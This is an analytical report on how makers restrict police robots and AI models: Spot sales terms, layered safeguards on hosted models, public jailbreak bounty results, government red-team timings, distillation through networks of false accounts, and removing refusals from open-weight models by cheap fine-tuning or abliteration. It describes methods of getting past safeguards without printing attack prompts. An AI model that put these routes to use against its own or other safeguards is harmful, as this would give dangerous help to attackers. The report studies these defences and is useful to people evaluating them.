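Outside funders often pay for robots that cost as much as several patrol cars, so the robots don't have to compete with the cars for money in a city's budget. The table draws on Kelly, The Independent, Focal News' *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026) and Garrick, in *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT*.

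| Agency | Machine | Price | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts State Police | two Spots | about $250,000 each | mostly state grants |
| Honolulu police | Spot | about $150,000 | federal pandemic relief |
| Seattle police | Spot | $360,000 | partly a federal emergency-management grant |
| San Diego police | TAC-CAT, an armoured vehicle that can run by remote control | nearly $400,000 | a donation from a SWAT support group |

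US police can also get robots from the military. The Defense Department has supplied bomb-disposal robots through its 1033 programme, which passes surplus equipment to police departments for little more than the cost of transport.

A city council can refuse a police machine even when it is free. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes down drone pilot program for police department* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the council rejected, on a 6–6 vote, a 75-day police drone trial that would have cost the city nothing. Members objected to the supplier's other customers, and residents had complained about surveillance. The same month, San Diego's council unanimously accepted a donated vehicle that the city's Privacy Advisory Board had approved. One member said he would have voted no without the board's support.

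Approval of a police robot doesn't guarantee much openness about its use. Seattle's council approved the grant for the police department's Spot robot in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). By November the police were planning to buy a second one, and officials would not say how often they used the first.

### What Boston Dynamics can enforce

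Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised in December 2025, forbid customers, including police, to use Spot as a weapon or part of one, or to hurt or frighten people or animals on purpose. American police customers must also take a training course and publish a policy on how they will use Spot before the first one arrives. The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons, but the terms do not say what it must permit or forbid, so a department could allow a great deal of lawful surveillance and still comply.

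A customer who breaks the weapons ban loses the software licence automatically, and Boston Dynamics "may disable some or all Product functionality". In 2020 Michael Perry, then a vice president, described a slower method in which the company could cancel the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the robot's licence, which would eventually deactivate it, according to FAD Magazine's *You can now buy Boston Dynamics's four legged Spot robot* (2020). An expiring licence could in principle stop even a robot that its owner keeps offline.

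Before Boston Dynamics can respond to misuse, it has to find out about it. Its *Spot Privacy Notice* says that robots send performance data only when connected to the internet, and that customers can switch this off. The company receives more detailed service logs only if the customer agrees. These terms are reasonable for a factory or a police force with confidential work, but under them the company would probably learn of an armed Spot from news reports.

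Boston Dynamics would have more power over a robot it had leased than over one it had sold. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) keeps the robot in the company's ownership, allows the company to inspect it on ten days' notice and forbids subletting without the company's consent. The company can act on credible information that a customer intends to break the terms, and can repossess the robot "wherever found". However, it is hard to imagine a company's staff taking a robot back from an unwilling army.

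There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of Boston Dynamics disabling one of its Spot robots for misuse. The closest thing to a test came in 2021, when a New York art collective mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let internet users control it in a gallery. The company condemned the stunt, and the robot stopped working properly during the event, according to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?*. The article does not suggest that the company caused the fault.

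### Customers refused and accepted

Boston Dynamics has refused a sale at least twice. In 2020 it turned down someone who wanted Spot for a haunted house, because that would make the robot look bad. In a more serious case, which became public in May 2026, a company that supplies police departments wanted to buy Spots and fit them with devices such as flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. Semafor's *Worker backlash over 'flash bang' grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* reports that, according to a former employee, Boston Dynamics' internal ethics committee had at first approved the sale.

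The contract would have limited the devices to incidents with hostages or with armed or barricaded suspects, and barred their use for controlling protests. Employees doubted that Boston Dynamics could make police follow these limits. One mentioned an unrelated police raid in which a flash-bang had critically injured a toddler. Boston Dynamics withdrew soon after a company-wide meeting, saying that the deal risked undermining its pledge against weapons.

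A second staff protest failed to stop a sale to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In September 2026 ICE agreed to pay Radeco, a Connecticut company, $1.3 million for four Spots, or about $325,000 each. Radeco adds an arm, a thermal camera and explosives sensors to the robots. Nearly 300 people, about a fifth of Boston Dynamics' workforce, signed an internal petition against the deal, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot*. Management stood by the sale. ICE said the main users would be its investigators of cross-border crime, for work such as inspecting tunnels, and Boston Dynamics denied that the robots would support detentions or deportations.

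The two decisions are consistent if the pledge is about what people attach to a robot. The first buyer wanted to add a device that can injure people, and ICE did not. But many of the employees objected to the customer, and neither the pledge nor the sales terms exclude any agency because of its record.

It is unclear what would happen if ICE broke the terms. Boston Dynamics did not answer that question when the public radio station WBUR asked, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal* lists the options as ending the warranty, software updates or the licence, or going to court. It also reports that the company says it has found no violations.

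None of these would help someone facing the robot at the time. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that if agents used robot dogs to corral migrants, the practical checks would be the operator, the network settings the government had chosen and accountability afterwards, "not a vendor override". He is probably right about a single incident, but over months an agency that lost updates, repairs and eventually its licence would find its robots much less useful.

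### Does exempting the state miss the gravest misuse?

Critics of voluntary pledges argue that restrictions which exempt the state do not address the worst misuse. The record supports much of this argument. The most significant armed robots belonged to the Chinese army, the US Marines and the Dallas police, while the best-documented private case involved a robot with a paintball gun in an art gallery. States also have the money to arm robots in large numbers and can authorise their own use of them.

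But these cases happened without an exemption. The open letter did not permit the Chinese army to arm a Unitree robot, and Boston Dynamics' terms forbid police to arm a Spot. Deleting the sentence about existing government technologies would therefore change very little. The pledge failed in Unitree's case because nobody had to check what customers did, and it does not bind companies that never signed. A government refused by one company can buy from another. Kelly reports that ICE had already spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor that does similar jobs to Spot and can also deploy smoke bombs.

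A refusal still has some effect. When Boston Dynamics refused to supply one of the most agile robots on the market for use with flash-bangs, the buyer had to find another machine or give up the idea. The refusal also cost the company revenue it wanted for its humanoid programme. A company under more financial pressure, or one whose government can punish it for refusing, might well decide differently.

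### Police safety and who should set the limits

Police argue that they need robots to avoid risking lives. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. Police sent in a Spot to corner him, then used tear gas and arrested him. State trooper John Ragosa, who operated the robot, said the suspect was stunned by it. In San Diego, police borrowed a TAC-CAT for a 31-hour standoff with a gunman.

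These accounts are believable, but they come from people with a stake in the machines, and they don't show what would have happened with a cheaper tracked robot of the kind bomb squads have used since the 1980s. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, told Kelly that the question is whether the extra mobility of legs is worth the cost and complexity. In Hyannis, a robot that could climb stairs and open doors may well have been worth it.

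The safety argument is much stronger for using robots in reconnaissance than for using them to kill. Police usually justify lethal force by citing an immediate threat to someone's life. Sending a robot instead of an officer removes the threat to that officer, and therefore one of the main reasons for shooting. Hostages or bystanders can still be in danger, and San Francisco wrote its short-lived policy for such emergencies.

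Beryl Lipton of the digital rights group EFF thinks the law should set the limits, because nobody can "really rely on the goodwill of a particular company". She compared robots with guns, whose permitted uses do not depend on who made them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, supports using robots in situations that police have specified in writing in advance.

Elected bodies are not always stricter than companies. San Francisco's supervisors approved lethal robots by a wide margin before changing their minds, much as Boston Dynamics' ethics committee approved the flash-bang sale before staff objected. But the supervisors voted in public, so residents knew what to protest and whom to blame, while the public learned about the flash-bang deal mainly because former employees talked to a journalist.

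City councils also have no authority over ICE, which answers to the federal government. In the summer of 2026 Congress gave the agency more than three times its annual funding. A national law could bind ICE, and could also write into law some of the powers that Boston Dynamics now holds by contract. For example, it could require makers to disable a misused robot when a court orders it. Someone outside a police department could then switch off the department's robot, and a mistaken order during a hostage rescue could get someone killed.

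## Hosted AI models: refusals, accounts and regional bans

Boston Dynamics can disable a misused Spot only if it learns of the misuse. The developer of a hosted AI model is in a much stronger position, because every request passes through the developer's servers. Users cannot open the hardware or replace the firmware, so to jailbreak the model they have to find wording that gets it to produce something the developer has forbidden.

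### Five layers of restriction

The first restriction is the account, which lets a developer set different limits for different people, whereas a console's lock treats every owner alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that look risky and allows more from organisations and people whose identity and work it has checked.

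Developers also exclude whole regions. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access in China, and in 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Nobody outside Anthropic can delete the ban, whereas drone owners could remove the no-fly zones that DJI stored on its drones. But to enforce it, Anthropic has to rely on where a connection appears to come from and on what customers say about themselves.

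In the third layer, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. These refusals are less exact than a console's pass-or-fail signature check, because they depend on how the model interprets a request, and people can phrase the same request in many ways. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, probably exist for any model of this kind, and it tries to make them slow and laborious to find.

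Separate filters, also called classifiers, check what users send and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company built its filters. Anthropic wrote a list of principles that allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude then generated many example requests and answers, some in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the filters on them. OpenAI uses a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology or computer security, and a slower model to decide which answers to block. As on the Xbox One, an attacker who gets past one layer still has to get past the next.

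The developer of a hosted model can repair a filter for every user at once. Users can't stay on the old version, so a jailbreak that worked for all of them may stop working within a day. By contrast, PlayStation 5 owners could keep the Relapse jailbreak by declining an update, and a seized iPhone keeps its old flaws while the police hold it.

The last layer is monitoring, which can lead the developer to close an account. Markus Gaasedelen could restart an Xbox One millions of times on his own bench without Microsoft knowing, but anyone probing a hosted model sends every failed attempt to the company defending it. OpenAI's systems flag suspicious accounts for closer review, sometimes by staff, and the company may then watch an account more closely, restrict it or close it. Closing an account is a mild punishment if the user can easily open another, whereas a PlayStation owner whose console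 Sony has banned must buy a new one to get back online.

### Anthropic's public test

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get past a prototype of its filters and draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

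In February 2025 Anthropic opened a new test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, meaning those who got past at least one question, and about 3,700 hours of work. The filters held for five days. Over the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

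Four out of 339 is about 1.2 per cent. That would be a good result if each attacker worked alone, but the darknet argument applies to jailbreaks too, since one person can publish a method for everyone else. Developers can respond by repairing the filter, but Anthropic deliberately made no repairs during the test, so it was measuring the filters as if they were a lock on a device already sold. Participants also learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions.

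The programmer Simon Willison objected to the standard of success in the first test because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Anthropic's standard makes sense for an attacker who needs help with a long series of steps, but Willison is right about an attacker who needs only one answer.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later version that examines each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal only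 if it gets answers to all eight target questions that are as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers spent less than half as many hours as the public had, which may partly explain the better result.

Some of the methods that beat the earlier filters also made the model less useful. Its score on a test of PhD-level science fell from 74 per cent to as low as 32, so an attacker who extracts an answer this way may get a wrong one. But the loss varied a lot between methods, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

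### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests developers' safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. A jailbreak counted only if it worked across a range of forbidden requests and produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The table gives the expert time needed to find one. The third and fourth rows come from a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, summarised on the page for Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*. The last row comes from *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

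| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system | biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| A single model | biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model | other harms | about 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) | cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The first two rows show how much safeguards can improve. The experts used a jailbreak that was already public on the earlier system, but had to invent their own for the later one. The improvement can be narrow, as the middle rows show. Developers have concentrated on biological weapons, and the institute found that some systems answered certain other malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so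 the protection comes mainly from the developer's work on safeguards.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, which the provider of a hosted model can do for all users at once, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the fix worked.

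These times are for specialists with unusual access. OpenAI has given the institute prototypes of its safeguards, let it read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off some enforcement during tests. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Even so, seven hours is much less than the two weeks the Darknavy researchers spent on the code limiting a Unitree humanoid's movements.

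In the cost condition, the search cost F is low, but the attacker may have to pay it repeatedly. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a seven-hour jailbreak costs $1,400, and a new one every week for a year costs $72,800. That total would deter most hobbyists but not a state, and it assumes that the developer notices and fixes each jailbreak within a week.

Closing accounts can do more to stop attacks than filters alone. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat leading filters from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the attack took hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary user who set off the filters that often would probably lose the account long before the attack succeeded.

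OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals, before any filter is applied. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement because, as OpenAI notes in the system card, its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to beat earlier models.

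Four private organisations also attacked Astra with its filters in place. To succeed, they had to get help that OpenAI's policies forbid without making the model too much worse at the task, and none did. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and the company then added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the filters' rules, which outsiders can't see. Together, the results suggest that Astra is hard to jailbreak from outside but that usable jailbreaks still exist.

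### Resellers and false accounts

People in a region that a developer excludes can get access without a jailbreak by using an account in someone else's name. Russian units did this when they paid Ukrainians to register Starlink terminals. The trade in accounts for AI models is much larger and largely automated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

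Some of the customers were rival AI companies that wanted to copy Claude's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

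Anthropic's next report on the subject, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers. The September figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
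|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |

Alibaba's total alone is more than nine times the February figure for all three companies. Part of the increase may come from better detection, but Anthropic's ban and public accusations did not stop the copying.

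According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also collected realistic questions by forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, then displayed the answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through 5,380 fake accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic made similar allegations against Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, according to The Next Web.

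Moonshot's figures work out at about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which an ordinary customer could easily send. The content of the requests is little help in detecting distillation either, since asking a model to analyse data or write code is harmless in itself and no filter against weapons would block it. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Monitoring for distillation therefore depends on linking thousands of accounts that each look normal.

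#### What the accused companies said

The companies have said very little. Moonshot declined to comment in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The article adds that DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another of the seven, did not respond to a request sent outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to suppress those companies.

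The counts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accused and has long supported US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, a CNN report (Liu, 2026), Anthropic presents the copying as a reason to keep those limits. But it also gave specific grounds for its accusations. For example, it matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen some of the same activity on their platforms. NDTV Profit, citing The Information, reports that China has since opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over customers' data reaching Claude, so the Chinese authorities apparently took at least that part of the allegations seriously. The broad accusation is probably true, even if the exact totals are uncertain.

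### What the restrictions cost other users

Filters sometimes refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's 2025 filters raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The later version refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries during a month of normal use and added only about 1 per cent to the running cost. At that refusal rate, a service with 100 million harmless queries a day would still refuse 50,000 of them.

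Those refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles what the filters are meant to block, so an average over all users understates the effect on them. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's models on biology requests. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 1 per cent for the earlier model.

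OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. It offers vetted access to some security specialists and to life-science organisations. This helps a university laboratory more than an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them. Applicants must also tell the company who they are and what they are working on, which may be difficult if the project is confidential.

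Anthropic bans users in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). Location and ownership are only rough indicators of those risks. A teacher in Chengdu can't open an account, and a design office in Munich can't buy access if a Chinese company owns it, however harmless their work. Meanwhile, the AI companies that Anthropic most wanted to exclude were sending it millions of requests. The ban forced them to use false accounts, which Anthropic could close, but like DJI's no-fly zones, it was most effective against people who followed the rules.

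Relaying also harmed users who had no part in it. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers entered passwords, company secrets and surveillance data, believing they were using a Chinese model. According to Anthropic, one request contained video from hundreds of cameras, including some outside Chinese military facilities. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a ban meant to protect American security led Chinese companies to send Chinese security data to an American company.

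### What a developer cannot take back

A hosted model's developer can close a jailbreak within hours and cut off the person who used it. But this comes too late if that person wanted only one piece of information, because they already have it and no longer need the jailbreak. The owner of a jailbroken PlayStation, by contrast, needs the jailbreak to keep working, but Sony can't easily reach a console that stays offline.

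How much it matters that one answer gets past a model's safeguards depends on the task. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of its biological safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Each new question gives the company another chance to notice the misuse. This argument is reasonable for a laboratory project that takes months, but much weaker for working attack software, which the user can copy and run after losing the account.

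Distillation is the clearest case of copying that a developer can't undo. If Anthropic closed every false account, the companies would still have the exchanges they collected and any models they trained on them. Anthropic thinks such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a company releases one for download, no developer can monitor how people use it or block them from using it.

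Keeping a model from the general public seems to help. All the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September targeted models on general sale, and none targeted Mythos, which it had released only to selected users. Resellers can't easily hide a false account when the developer has vetted every customer. But Anthropic can only report the campaigns it found, and limiting a model to a few users makes it of little value to everyone else.

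A restriction can delay misuse even if some users get around it. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. Distillation shortens that delay. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to distill its models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

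## Open-weight models: licences, removed knowledge and retraining

A developer gives up most of the control it has over a hosted model when it publishes the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. The developer has no user accounts to close, and it can't see what people ask or update their copies. A jailbroken PlayStation 5 still needs Sony's servers for online play, and a robot dog needs spare parts, but a downloaded model needs nothing more from its developer.

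Restrictions built into an open-weight model are the extreme case of an on-device lock. The model's holder can read and change every parameter, while the owner of an Xbox One has to get past a chip that Microsoft designed to resist them. All copies of a model are identical, so a change that removes a restriction from one copy works on the rest ("break once, break everywhere"). Other users don't have to repeat the work, because whoever does it first can publish the altered model for them to download.

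The main remaining obstacle is size. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But people can rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model for them. The company could add filters and close accounts, but nothing in the model forces it to.

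### What it costs to remove refusals

Developers train open models to refuse dangerous requests, much as they train hosted ones. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed that this training does little to protect a model that people can download. They spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which means they trained the finished model further on selected examples. It then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Another method, abliteration, removes refusals by editing the parameters directly.

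By comparison, a seven-hour jailbreak of a hosted model, at an assumed cost of $1,400, might stop working the next day, while a retrained open model keeps answering as long as somebody has the file.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to train away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each one a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Customers can even remove safeguards by accident when they retrain a model on their own harmless documents.

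A developer therefore has to judge an open model by what it could do after a hostile user has retrained it. OpenAI tried to estimate this for its gpt-oss models by retraining them itself before their release in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both remained less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

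OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also argues that releasing the models would give attackers little that they lacked, because some other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. That is reasonable for one release. But if every developer compares its model with the best open one and adds only a little, open models can still become much more capable over many releases, without any single company deciding to publish something dangerous.

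The test also covered only OpenAI's own training methods of 2025, which were probably better than most attackers'. An attacker in 2028 can apply that year's methods to the same file, just as police can try newer methods on an iPhone they have already seized.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model never trained on text about a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

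The filter worked in two stages. A language model first drew up a list of telling terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. Any training document with at least two of those terms went to a second, more thorough program, which checked whether it dealt with the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents needed only the first stage, so the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training did. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total.

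The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also tested its models without showing them the choices side by side. On that second test the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge had not declined.

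#### How much retraining the models withstood

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the documents that had supplied the word list. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

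O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", and somebody who can run that many can easily run more. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 an hour for each processor.

The main expense in retraining is the training material. The set of documents and questions used in the study had cost its creators more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help. Material on real weapons could be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. In the cost condition, filtering therefore raises F from under $200 to perhaps $50,000, which would stop a lone amateur but not a state. If anyone published the retrained model, other people could use it without paying any of that cost, which would average $5 per download over 10,000 downloads.

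#### What filtering did not prevent

Filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. When given a passage containing the answer, they did well on questions they could not otherwise have answered. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

The researchers note that a user who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. This is a fair reply for the simple questions in their test, but a weaker one for a model that can search for itself, compare dozens of papers and explain where an experiment went wrong. The models tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, were too small to show how much those abilities would matter. A larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was trained on.

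Filtering training data doesn't suit every kind of harm. When other teams removed abusive text, their models were not consistently harder to retrain to produce it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because a model learns them from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas it needs no special knowledge to produce abuse.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

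Hacking requires specific knowledge, such as how a known flaw works, but also the ability to read code, run tools and persist through a long task. Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it announced in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company noticed that material on hacking and on finding software flaws had ended up in both its training texts and its practice tasks, in which a model earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed this material and kept the general programming work.

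The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports results from the company's own test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro, which has the precautions, scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version without them scored 90.5. The previous model scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web.

The new model gained 57.5 points before filtering, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Most of the improvement in hacking apparently came from being better at programming in general. The figures can also be read as more favourable to filtering, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and those it newly failed may have been among the hardest. Moonshot's figures are not enough to show which reading is closer to the truth, but on either one, K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than the model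 it replaced.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a joint test by the British and American agencies, shortly before Moonshot published K3's parameters. TechInformed reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if directed to do so and given access to the network.

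The skill of attacking software is hard to remove from a model because attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and understanding what it allows. A model that couldn't do this would be a poor programmer, and programming is much of what customers pay for. Dangerous biology is easier to remove because few people who use a general model for work need to know how a virus becomes more infectious.

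The missing material would probably be easier to put back, too. Descriptions of software flaws are public and plentiful, since companies publish them so that others can protect themselves. An attacker who wanted to retrain K3.1 Pro would have a much easier search for data than the one O'Brien and colleagues hoped would delay a would-be bioterrorist.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest standard, because a model that trails the best hosted models would probably meet it without any filtering, and those models come with controls that an open model lacks.

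### What happened to Llama's ban on military use

A licence can prohibit a use without making it technically impossible. Meta's terms for its open Llama models banned military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no way of switching the model off.

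The case is weak evidence about military strength, because the model was small and already old, as Meta pointed out, and the researchers did not say whether anybody had put the tool into service. It is stronger evidence about enforcement. The breach became known only because the researchers published a paper about it, and Meta would have found no trace of a laboratory that kept quiet.

Three days after the report, Meta announced an exemption from its ban, making Llama available to US defence and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Until then the ban had probably hindered Lockheed Martin more than the Chinese army, because Lockheed Martin can be sued in an American court.

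Licences still matter to businesses. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Moonshot's licence for that model as restrictive, and a large cloud company could hardly ignore its terms while selling the model openly. Someone who uses the model to break into computers is already committing a crime and won't be deterred by breaching a licence.

### How far open models lag behind

Restrictions on a hosted model can keep an ability from people only while no open model has it. If open models are six months behind, the filters on a new hosted model can limit access to its new abilities for about six months. After that, someone blocked by the filters can use an open model instead and remove its refusals for a small sum.

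Estimates of the lag vary with what people measure. The table draws on The Decoder, the research group Epoch AI, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 tests.

| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general score, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
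| Best open models, general score, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models, earlier estimate by UK AISI | 4–7 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.3, hacking skills | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Open models, nine public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models, eight private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The current lag is about three months on a general score and about twice that for hacking. The shorter figures call for some caution because results differ between public and private tests, and developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. But the lag was longer at the start of 2025, when UK AISI put it at six to ten months.

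The gap between open and closed models may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* says that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. If so, Anthropic's search for false accounts also protects its filters, because it delays the arrival of an open model that would make them pointless.

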